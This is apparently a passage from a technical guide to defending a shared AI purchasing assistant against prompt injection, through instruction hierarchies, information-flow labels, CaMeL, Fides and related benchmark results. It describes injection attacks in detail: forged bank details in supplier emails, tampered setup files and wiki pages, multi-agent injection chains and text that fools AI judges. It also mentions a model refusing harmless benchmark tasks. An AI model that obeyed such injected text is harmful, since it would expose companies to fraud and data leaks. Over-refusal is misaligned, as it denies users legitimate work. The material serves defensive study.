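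| Change a supplier's bank details | Accountant, after phoning the supplier | Nobody | Accountant |
| Change the spending limit or the list of approved suppliers | Operator | Nobody | Operator |

Six of the assistant's nine channels don't appear in the table: the web reader, supplier email, the supplier's agent, the ledger, the shared memory and the payment tool. They supply information that the assistant needs for these actions, but they may not order them. A note in memory that the accountant approved an invoice is therefore only a report of an approval, and the assistant has to check it against the accountant's own message.

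### When the buyer and the accountant disagree

A ranking of the two users could not replace the table, because a ranking works only if the higher person may do everything the lower person may do. The buyer may place orders but not pay invoices, and the accountant may do the reverse. If the designer ranked the accountant first, the accountant could order goods and pay for them without involving anyone else. Companies divide purchasing between people to prevent this. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving an AI access to a company's email, procurement, accounting and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity.

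Suppose an approved supplier offers 15% off a large paper order if the company pays a deposit by Friday. The buyer tells the assistant to place the order and pay the deposit today. The accountant replies that the company is making no advance payments this quarter and that the assistant should order from the usual supplier instead.

Each user has given one instruction within their authority and one outside it. The accountant decides whether to pay the deposit, and the buyer chooses the supplier. The assistant therefore pays nothing and places no order, because the supplier's terms need the accountant's approval and the buyer hasn't asked to order from the usual supplier. It tells both users what is blocked and who can unblock it. Meanwhile, if the buyer agrees, it can ask the supplier to drop the deposit, since negotiating is the buyer's job.

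If the two can't settle it, the decision goes to someone the operator named in advance, such as the finance director. The assistant shouldn't break the tie by judging who has the better argument or by following whoever wrote last.

### The instruction hierarchy

Many developers rely on a simpler arrangement called an instruction hierarchy. Model makers train their models to rank messages by role and to follow the higher-ranked message when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 with three ranks: system messages from the model's provider, then user messages, then tool results. OpenAI later added developer messages between system and user messages.

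Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting from the highest role down. At each step:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the developer wants replies in English and the user wants a single sentence. The set of acceptable replies shrinks to those in English, then to those that are also one sentence long. If a supplier's email contains a demand for a reply in French, the model ignores it because no reply left in the set is in French.

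The formula gives a different result if the email's request doesn't conflict with any other instruction. A request to mention the supplier's premium paper is compatible with a one-sentence reply in English, so a model applying the rule as written would follow it. Many injected instructions conflict with nothing, because users rarely think to forbid what an attacker will ask for. Ranking tool results last is therefore a weaker protection than giving them no authority. A designer who reads that a model follows a hierarchy should check which of the two its maker intends.

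### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI intends the stricter rule. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first. They come only from the document itself, and nobody can override them. System instructions are next, then developer instructions, user instructions, and finally guidelines, which context is enough to override. OpenAI reserves the system level for itself, so the operator of the purchasing assistant would count as a developer. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates some to them.

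OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the division of power as a set of nested limits, in which OpenAI sets the bounds, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. The blogger thezvi compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. One difference is that the duty to control side effects moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it.

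Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It sets a default order of trust, with Anthropic first, then operators, then users, though operators can't remove certain protections for users. According to thezvi, OpenAI works mainly through rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

The companies largely agree on how to handle tool results. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains an order, Claude should take the order's presence into account and act on what its principals want.

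OpenAI and Anthropic differ more over how to treat other agents. OpenAI's 2025 edition has no separate role for them, so a message from another agent gets the authority of whichever role the developer's software delivers it in. A tool result has no authority, but developers connecting agents can easily pass the message along as a user message by mistake, which gives it a user's authority. The 2026 edition adds that a model shouldn't get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden work. Anthropic classifies agents by their position. An agent that directs Claude as an operator or user would is a principal, and any other agent is a source of information. If an agent passes on an approval it had no power to give, the message counts only as a report that somebody approved.

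How the rules treat multiple users matters most for the purchasing company. In OpenAI's 2025 edition, all users share one level, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. If the accountant puts a payment on hold at ten o'clock and the buyer writes "pay it" at eleven, the buyer's instruction prevails by default. The operator can prevent this with a developer message that sets out who decides what, since developer messages outrank both users. Anthropic's constitution explicitly lets an operator tell Claude how much authority each user has. For example, one user may be in charge of a project's design while another controls its resources. Under either approach, the software has to reliably identify the author of each message to the model.

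In 2026, OpenAI kept the rule that later instructions override earlier ones, with a slight qualification. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. When the user later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check first, then order it if the user confirms. thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. The objection is stronger in a shared system, where the person who confirms the exception may not be the person who made the rule.

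### Training a model to respect the ranking

To train this behaviour, developers need many examples of conflicting instructions and a reliable way to grade the answers. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI found three problems with the obvious methods. A model may fail because the task is hard rather than because it misjudged the ranking. If a second model grades the answers, it makes mistakes that the first can learn to exploit. A model can also score well by refusing everything that looks suspicious.

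Their dataset, IH-Challenge, therefore uses very simple tasks. Each has an instruction, such as "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'", from a high-ranking role; an empty slot for a lower-ranking message; and a short Python program that grades the response. Some tasks combine up to six such instructions. A language model drafts the tasks along with sample answers that should pass or fail, and the researchers keep only the tasks whose program grades the samples correctly. The program checks only the high-ranking instruction, so the grade stays valid whatever text later fills the slot.

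During training, a second model with no safety training fills the slot with a message intended to make the first model break the rule. It checks whether the message worked and revises it until it runs out of attempts. The first model then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning makes the responses that passed more likely. Because the attacker practises on the current version of the first model, the attacks get harder to resist as that model improves. To discourage blanket refusals, one group of tasks contains harmless requests worded to look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

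Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small model from 2025, in this way. Their results, which also appear in OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), include these scores:

| Test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System instruction against user instruction | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer instruction against user instruction | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System instruction against developer instruction | 0.86 | 0.86 |
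| Harmless tasks from IH-Challenge that look forbidden | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The improvement carried over to situations unlike the training tasks, which is the most encouraging result. When human testers adapted their attacks to the model, it followed the higher-ranking instruction 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The trained model also reached the top of an internal OpenAI test of prompt injection against agents, though that test uses a fixed set of attacks.

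However, the model got no better at putting system instructions above developer instructions, so training on the hierarchy doesn't necessarily improve every pair of ranks. Its ordinary chat answers got somewhat worse, and a separate score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The training tasks are also very different from deciding whether a buyer may release a deposit. They mostly involve including certain words, following formats and keeping secrets, because a short program can check those.

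### More than four ranks

A system with two users, a skill file, a memory and several tools soon needs more ranks than the four roles provide. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply a longer ranking supplied in the prompt. They tagged each instruction with a number and told the model to follow the one with the lower number when two conflicted. Their benchmark has 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the model solves a small programming problem under conflicting style instructions, such as to indent with tabs and to indent with spaces. These tasks have up to 12 ranks. The other 426 come from prompts for 46 real agents and have up to seven ranks.

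The best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got about 40% of the tasks right, and accuracy fell as the number of ranks rose. None of the instructions was disguised as an attack.

The 40% figure probably understates how well the models compare ranks. A coding task counted as correct only if the program worked and followed every winning instruction, and there were six on average. A model that got each one right 86% of the time, independently, would get all six right about 40% of the time. The ranks were also random, whereas in a real system they would usually match the priority a model already gives to a system prompt or a web page. A bigger worry for a designer is that accuracy dropped by more than eight percentage points when the researchers changed only the format of the tags. A company that tidied up its assistant's prompt after thorough testing could therefore change how reliably the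 assistant follows the ranks.

If each person has one number, twelve ranks still form a single ranking and can't express the division between the buyer and the accountant. Zhang and colleagues number each instruction, not each person, so software could in principle rank the accountant higher on payments and the buyer higher on orders. The software would first have to work out what each instruction is about. It would also have to remove fake tags from incoming text, since a supplier who knew the format could otherwise give an email the top rank.

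### Putting untrusted text in a tool result

If models trust tool results least, a developer might protect any prompt by presenting outside text as the result of an invented tool call. Researchers tried this in 2026 with seven models acting as judges. The models marked answers to school maths problems as correct or incorrect, scored answers from 1 to 10, or chose the better of two. An automated attacker wrote text meant to win a good verdict without giving a good answer.

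Disguising the text as a tool result didn't reliably help on any of the tasks, and in the maths task it usually made the attacks more successful. With the text in a mock tool result, a quarter of the attack searches against GPT-5.4 found a text that fooled it on at least 97% of the problems. When the researchers left the answer in the user's message and added a warning to the system message, at least three quarters of the searches found nothing that worked. A similar warning about the mock tool result barely helped.

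The researchers suspect that models learn to believe tools. In training, a search result or program output is usually a better guide to the facts than the user is, and many of the successful attacks included a claim that some system had already verified the answer. If the researchers are right, the tool role gives text low authority but high credibility, and an attack on a judge exploits the credibility. The experiment was small, though, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. When the researchers replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with more reasoning, the disadvantage of tool results disappeared, although attacks in tool results still succeeded 27% of the time. A developer who wants to use this trick should test it on the actual task.

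### Legitimate instructions inside data

Ignoring every instruction in a document would make many agents useless. A programmer who downloads a project may ask a coding agent to set it up by following the setup file. The file lists the packages to install and the commands to run, and the agent can't do the job without those instructions. An attacker who can edit the file can add a command, written in the same tone and format as the rest, that uploads the programmer's passwords.

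OpenAI's exception for delegated authority fits this case. The file has no authority of its own, but the programmer can lend it some for one task. The loan should have two limits:

authority of the file = authority of the user ∩ actions the task requires

The first limit prevents a file from authorizing anything the user couldn't. The second restricts the file to the task at hand, so the setup file may determine which packages to install but not what the assistant does with the programmer's passwords. In the purchasing system, the buyer might tell the assistant to order through a supplier's website by following the supplier's guide. The guide can determine which form to fill in and how to write the product codes, but the buyer still sets the quantity.

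The 2026 Model Spec gives similar examples. Clubic describes one in which a user lets ChatGPT pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. The model should still stop if the supplier's bank details have changed since the previous month, because that is a common sign of fraud. In another example, a user asks the model to apply the new security rules on a company's internal wiki, but the page contains instructions to switch off two-factor login and give administrator rights to outside accounts. The model should pause and ask before changing any setting, since someone may have tampered with the page.

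Delegation is hard to get right because users seldom specify how much authority they are delegating. A user who writes "Follow the setup file" hasn't specified whether the file may change system settings or install a program that starts with the computer. If the model decides this after reading the file, the file's author can influence the decision. It is safer to set the limits before the model reads the file, based on the user's request and what that kind of task usually needs. These limits will sometimes block something that an unusual but honest project requires.

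When a user lets an agent follow the instructions in a setup file, that permission should cover only the version the user approved, because the file may change later. If the file sends the agent to another page for further steps, that page should get at most the authority the file had, and preferably none until the user agrees.

The most difficult attacks stay within the limits. A forged invoice for $4,900, from a real supplier with unchanged bank details, meets both conditions in OpenAI's example. Most models should notice that an order to disable two-factor login is suspicious, and thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model much about difficult cases. A harder test would be a wiki page containing an instruction to trust a new software vendor's update server. The wording could be identical on a genuine page and a tampered one, so only someone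 who knows whether the company has hired the vendor could tell them apart.

Asking the user is the natural fallback, and some payment services start by asking about every purchase. According to ENSafrica's *When AI Picks Up The Tab* (2026), ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, requires the user to approve each purchase. OpenAI has suggested that users may later be able to delegate purchases within a spending limit, a product category or a period. Individual approvals are safer only while people read them. An accountant who confirms 60 routine payments a day will probably confirm the next one without reading it. Giving the system a narrow standing permission to pay routine invoices, and having it ask only about exceptions, may protect the company better.

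### Why a trained ranking is a tendency

Reinforcement learning makes good responses more likely on the kinds of conflicts that came up in training. It doesn't add a step where the model looks up the rank of each conflicting message and rejects the lower-ranked one. The model still judges who is speaking partly by style, as Ye and colleagues found, so a new phrasing can get a lower-ranked message obeyed even after thousands of other phrasings have failed.

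The companies that train the models make no stronger claim. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec. A score of 0.95 is a large improvement on 0.83, but it still means one failure in 20. If that score carried over to the purchasing assistant, and it faced 200 conflicts a month between its operator's rules and a user's request, it would get ten of them wrong. Its behaviour could also change when the provider updates the model, even if the operator's prompt stays the same.

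A trained ranking is still useful because many decisions are too vague for simple programmed rules. For example, a model can usually distinguish ordering instructions from an advertisement in a supplier's guide, which no simple program can do. The designer can leave such decisions to the model when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. Actions in the authority table that move money or change bank details need a software check that the model can't override.

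## Enforcing the partition outside the model

A software check on payments has to work even after an email has fooled the model. Training a model to rank its instructions makes it less likely to be fooled, but the check can't depend on that training. Most designs use information-flow control, which applies Denning's rules from the 1970s to an agent's messages and tool calls. The software labels each input by its origin and gives every new value the combined labels of the data used to produce it. The model may propose any tool call, but the software runs it only if the labels satisfy a fixed rule.

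### Labels, combinations and checks

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels made of sets of people. For each value x, let W(x) be the set of parties who could have influenced it and R(x) the set of parties who may read it. If a program or a model computes z from x and y, then

integrity: W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

confidentiality: R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

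When a system combines values, anything that could have influenced one input could have influenced the result, and only readers permitted to see every input may see the result. Suppose the purchasing assistant compares two private quotes, one readable by the buyer, the accountant and supplier A, and the other by the buyer, the accountant and supplier B. Only the buyer and the accountant may read the comparison. Many systems reduce integrity to two levels, trusted and untrusted, so the rule for influence becomes the least-trust rule, under which a value is untrusted if any of its inputs is.

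Before a tool call, the software checks the decision to make the call as well as each argument, meaning each value that goes into the tool. For a tool with arguments a₁, …, aₙ, it requires

W(decision) ⊆ P₀ and W(aᵢ) ⊆ Pᵢ for every i

where P₀ is the set of parties who may influence whether the tool runs, and Pᵢ is the set who may influence argument i. If the call sends data d to a set of recipients Q, the software also requires Q ⊆ R(d).

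The decision's label covers everything the model had read when it chose the call. In a program with branches, the label should also cover the condition that led to the call. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that adds the condition's label to every step inside a branch or loop. This catches implicit flows, such as when an emailed shipping notice triggers a payment.

### A payment with an account number from an email

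Suppose the accountant tells the assistant to pay a paper supplier's invoice for order 118. The ledger shows the company owes $1,240. An email from the supplier's address announces a change of bank and gives a new account number, which the assistant puts into the payment.

| Part of the payment | Where it came from | Who could have influenced it | Who may influence it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
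| Decision to pay | Accountant's message | Accountant | Accountant | Passes |
| Amount | Amount field in the ledger | Accounting staff | Accounting staff | Passes |
| Account number | Supplier email | Anyone who can write to the mailbox | Accounting staff | Fails |

The software blocks the call and can report that the account number caused the block. The assistant can then use the number on file or ask the accountant to check the new one by phone and endorse it.

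The confidentiality rule applies to the same call. The supplier will see the payment reference, so if the model had included a note about a rival's lower quote in it, the software would block the payment because the supplier isn't one of the note's permitted readers.

A list of permitted tools would have missed the changed account number, because the accountant wanted the payment tool to run. Li, Cao and Xiao call this kind of attack within-tool hijacking in *ToolFence* (2026). Their system ties each sensitive argument to the source the user named, such as a particular bill. When they removed those ties in one test, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, even though the system still checked which tools the agent used.

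In another of their tests, the full set of checks let through 5 of 285 unauthorised proposals. All five came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Labels show where a value came from, so they can't help once a fraudster has persuaded a user to enter the account number.

The trace also depends on the software tracking the origin of each part of the call separately. If one model reads the accountant's message, the ledger and the email, and then writes the whole call, every part has to be labeled with all three origins. The payment would fail even if the model used the account number on file.

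### One model with tools and one without

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern to get around this problem. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. The software between them stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables and gives the privileged model only the names. For example, the privileged model can call a payment tool with ACCOUNT_1 as the recipient without seeing what the variable contains.

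As long as the privileged model sees only trusted text, an email can't make it call a tool. This protection fails if the buyer pastes a stranger's email into a request and the software treats the whole message as the buyer's words.

The pattern doesn't protect the contents of the variables. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can still alter the value it returns. A hidden sentence in the supplier's email could make the model return a different account number or, in an example from Costa and colleagues, an empty summary.

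### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, adds labels to the two-model pattern and has the privileged model write the whole program in advance. If the accountant asked the assistant to pay for order 118 using the bank details in the supplier's latest email, the program might look like this:

```
email   = latest_email(supplier="paper supplier")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
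amount  = ledger_amount(order=118)
pay(account, amount)
```

The privileged model writes these lines before any tool has run. A custom interpreter then executes them, records the sources and permitted readers of each value, and applies the operator's policies before each tool call. A policy that accepts account numbers only from the ledger would stop the last line.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted text, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted results may determine which of the plan's branches the program takes, but they can't add a branch. The email in the example can't make the program open personnel files, because no line of the program opens them. But without a policy on account numbers, the email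 can still redirect the money.

A plan can also be so loose that the guarantee means little. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs, the privileged model wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose which tools to use, even though the program was following its plan.

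Garby and colleagues also found faults in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels:

- Inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text makes the result count as trusted.
- The interpreter raises a variable's label only when an assignment runs, so it misses the implicit flows that Denning described.
- The loop that reruns failed programs sits outside the interpreter, and each refusal can reveal one bit of a secret.

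An attacker who can only send email doesn't write the program, so they would have trouble exploiting the second and third faults. The first fault is more worrying because ordinary programs insert values into text all the time.

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked the first to send a coworker a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The second agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first agent put the summary into its request to the third. The third treated the whole request as its user's words and sent the email, even though each agent had followed its own plan. The researchers' remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents in separate fields, with software that keeps tool results out of the instruction field.

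### Fides

A program written in advance handles surprises badly. If an invoice refers to a second document, CaMeL can open it only if the plan already allowed for that. Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets a planning model choose one step at a time and tracks the labels as it goes. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has read so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The software can do this field by field, so the planner might see an email's date but not its text.

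The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The planner can also read the value itself, but every decision it makes afterwards carries the value's label.

Fides can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to one of a short list of options, so that the planner gets some information without being exposed to the text. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, which leaves no room for an injected instruction, so a policy may allow it to be used in an important action. But an answer with few bits can still cause a lot of damage. If the question is whether the goods have arrived, a false "yes" could release a $5,000 payment.

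With its checks on, Fides blocks a consequential action unless the decision to take it and any sensitive arguments come from trusted sources. It also prevents the agent from copying confidential data directly to people who aren't allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues deliberately don't block indirect leaks, so someone who can see which tools the agent used, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the confidential data. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost all publicly visible actions once the agent had read something confidential.

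These guarantees assume that the user's messages, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the tools are trustworthy, and that the data labels are correct. They do not cover a poisoned tool description.

Correct labels don't ensure good decisions, either. In one test, the user asked for a password change if a recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner saw the amounts and dates but not the hidden descriptions. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without looking further, which broke none of the rules.

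### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack server, and has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill. Each security test combines a user task with an attacker's goal, such as transferring money, and hides instructions for that goal in data the agent will read. A program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

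| Test | Defence | Successful attacks | User tasks completed without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | None | 152 | 84% |
| | Label checks on an ordinary agent | 0 | 42% |
| | Fides with label checks | 0 | 50% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-max | None | 21.2% | 66.3% |
| | CaMeL | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| | ToolFence | 0.0% | 64.3% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking only | CaMeL without policies | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
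| | CaMeL with policies | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |

The task scores for GPT-4o are simple averages over the four environments. CaMeL without policies is close to the two-model pattern alone, since it separates the models but doesn't check the data.

CaMeL and Fides stop nearly every attack in the benchmark, but agents that use them complete far fewer tasks. ToolFence lowered task success by only 2 percentage points in its developers' own test. Costa and colleagues report that Fides completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, but that planner has the same label checks. An undefended agent's completion rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of Fides. Both sets of figures for CaMeL come from developers of rival systems, who may not have tuned it as well as their own. Li and colleagues also found that CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent on 200 AgentDojo cases, compared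 with 1.6 times for ToolFence.

The policies are supposed to block some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and make a payment according to its contents. Other failures occur because models handle hidden variables clumsily, and these become rarer as models improve. With o1, an early reasoning model, Fides's lead over the basic planner with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. On a different benchmark for industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

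Much of the security comes from separating the models. Garby and colleagues examined the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking environment. In 97, the attack needs a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include, so setting the plan early is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attack could succeed within a normal plan, and only a check on the data or a model that resists the attack can stop it.

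AgentDojo's standard attacks have also become too easy for recent models to resist. With no other defence, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a multi-agent version of the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of that version's 97 tasks even when they contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks. An attack success rate of zero may therefore be weak evidence that a defence works.

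In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) dealt with this by simulating a model that always obeys injections. Whenever a subagent in the Slack environment read an injection, they replaced its prompt with the attacker's text alone. Without policies, up to 42% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model. With label checks, none succeeded in 735 runs for each of four models. The checks also reduced the number of completed tasks, from 523 to 351 for Claude Opus 4.7. This is better evidence for label checks than the table, because the checks blocked the injections even when the model obeyed the attacker.

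CaMeL did worse on attacks that AgentDojo doesn't cover. In Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-max, 12.3% of attacks through poisoned tool descriptions succeeded, as did 35.2% of attacks that spread their instructions over many records in a long task. Attackers who adapt to a particular set of policies may succeed even more often.

### Over-tainting

The ordinary agent with label checks did badly because of over-tainting, also called label creep, in which one untrusted item lowers the label of everything after it. The software then blocks every later action that requires trust, as under Biba's low-water mark policy. In Costa and colleagues' test, adding the checks cut success on Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%.

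Over-tainting gets worse when agents pass messages to one another. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this without a language model. Each task had 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a sensitive label, and an agent that received labelled data kept the label from then on. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the share of calls carrying the label was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central orchestrator than when agents were connected directly, because the orchestrator picked up labels from one agent and passed them on to the next.

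Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it. The simulation was about secrets, but labels for untrusted data combine in the same way.

### Finer labels and isolated subtasks

One remedy is to label smaller pieces of data. For example, software can label an email's timestamp as trusted if the mail server sets it, and the body as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends existing message boundaries and roles as practical units for labeling. It also suggests that a valid signature on a supplier's technical documentation might justify a less restrictive label.

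Finer labels stop helping when a model reads several pieces together. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that estimates which inputs affected a tool call and drops the labels of the others. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. No attack got past the integrity policy in that test. A designer who uses such estimates still accepts a low error rate instead of a guarantee, and probably should not do so for payments.

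Simpler tracking also makes mistakes. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a competing tracker, reports that Fides raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 real influences in 400 scenarios. Some of the misses involved text that a model had reworded or that reappeared in a later session, so labels also have to persist through summarising and storage.

Another remedy is to read the untrusted material in an isolated subtask. In Zhou and colleagues' system, an agent can start a subagent whose label falls as it reads, while the main agent's label stays the same. The subagent returns its result in a sealed form that the main agent can pass on without opening. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, the subagent may use tools, as long as each call passes the check for what it has read. In the purchasing system, one subagent could read a supplier's email and write back to that supplier about a delivery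 date. The subagent could not make payments, but the main agent could keep paying other invoices.

### Endorsement and approval fatigue

When untrusted information has to affect an important action, somebody must decide whether to trust it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email listing ten jobs. If the agent reads the email before the user endorses it, the agent's context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each of the ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten without asking again.

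One approval request is easier to read carefully than ten, but endorsing a whole email is risky because the endorsement also covers any extra task an attacker has hidden in it. An endorsement is safer when it covers one value for one purpose, as with the account number that the accountant confirms by phone.

A program can also contain endorsements. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, writes them into its plan before it reads any outside data. With Qwen3.7-plus, this raised completed banking runs from 30 to 36 out of 48. Across three models, attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Without the endorsement, the software would have blocked the false payment, but also a legitimate one requested the same way.

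Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing a value's integrity in their system can't weaken its protection of secrets. The accountant can therefore vouch for an account number without allowing anyone new to see it.

All these designs can fall back on human approval, but this risks approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission requests.

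Label checks can reduce how often an agent asks a person for approval. Kolluri and colleagues point out that many products already ask for approval before consequential actions because they can't tell which ones are safe. An undefended agent would therefore need a person watching it, so comparing it with a fully automatic secure agent makes the secure agent look worse than it is. On AgentDojo, basic label checks reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task success. Their own agent, Prudentia, also tells the model the rules so that it can take them into account when planning. It reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and, without human help, completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides.

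These counts assume that the user approves every legitimate request, and they don't measure whether the user would notice a bad one. The content of each request matters as well as the number of requests. An accountant has something to check if the request shows the new account number next to the one on file, with the source of each, but very little if it only asks whether to continue with the payment.

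### The Agents Rule of Two

A designer who doesn't want to track labels can take away a capability instead. The Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published in October 2025, concerns three properties of an agent:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three and can't continue in a new session with an empty context, a person must supervise the agent or some other reliable check must validate its actions.

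The purchasing assistant has all three properties, so the company would have to split it. One session could read email and web pages and write to suppliers, with no access to the ledger or the payment tool. A second could read the ledger and make payments, but receive no outside text. Notes from the first session and the ledger's description fields, which may contain suppliers' text, would have to stay out of the second session, or it would have all three properties again. The first session could still pass on an order number if software checked that the order existed.

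An auditor can check this rule from a list of each session's inputs and tools, without inspecting every value. However, the rule is much coarser than label checks. A session with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an injected email could make the first session promise a supplier a large order, even though that session couldn't pay for one. The rule also blocks some safe combinations, such as paying a known account in the same session that reads an unrelated email.

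### Dividing trust by risk

Instead of a fixed limit, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, propose a score. Their Belief-Intention-Permission framework divides an agent's work into forming beliefs from its inputs, forming an intention to act, and getting permission to carry it out. An action may go ahead if

(b × i) / r ≥ θ

where b is the trust in the agent's beliefs, i is the trust in its intention, r is the risk of the action and θ is a threshold, normally greater than 1. The framework uses two thresholds. At or above the higher one, the agent acts on its own. Between the two, it asks a person. Below the lower one, the software blocks the action.

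Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 2 for the payment with the new account number. The email came from the supplier's usual address but the number is new, so b might be 0.6. The accountant asked for the payment, so i might be 0.9. If r is 0.4, the score is 0.54 / 0.4 = 1.35, and the assistant asks the accountant. But suppose the email also includes a convincing copy of the invoice with the right order number, which an attacker who had seen the real invoice could have produced. If the copy raises b to 0.9, the score becomes 0.81 / 0.4, or about 2.03, and the assistant pays without asking.

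None of these numbers has an obvious source. The company could estimate b from its records, as the share of new account numbers that turned out to be genuine. But if it had seen 40 changes and no fraud, the true fraud rate could still be as high as about 7%. The company also can't learn much from past rates about an attacker who is choosing what to write. A model could estimate b instead, but then the email's author could influence the estimate directly.

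The scale for r is arbitrary too. Doubling every risk score halves every result, so the thresholds mean nothing until someone has calibrated them against real decisions. Comparing costs may be clearer. If the chance of fraud is 2% and the payment is $1,240, the expected loss is about $25, so a $10 phone call is worth making. The company would still have to estimate the chance of fraud, but it could at least compare the estimate with what happened later.

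Another problem with multiplication is that strong trust in one part can make up for weak trust in another. The accountant's clear wish to pay the supplier raises the score, even though it has no bearing on whether the account number is genuine. Checking the label on each argument prevents this.

Shi and colleagues argue that fixed permissions can't govern agents, and support this with a proof that no general method can predict whether an arbitrary agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. But a payment tool can reject unknown account numbers without predicting what the agent will do. Their argument is stronger for permissions that have both harmless and harmful uses, such as reading email, which an agent could do to summarise a meeting or to collect password-reset links. A risk score could help there by flagging unusual requests for a person to review. The score should only be able to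 add checks, so that a favourable score can't override a failed check on an account number.

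## Controlling what enters shared memory

Label checks usually follow a value through a single task. The purchasing assistant also saves notes for later tasks, and a note can lose its label when it is saved to memory. If the software then treats the note as the assistant's own knowledge, a supplier's claim can pass a check in a later task that it would have failed in the original one.

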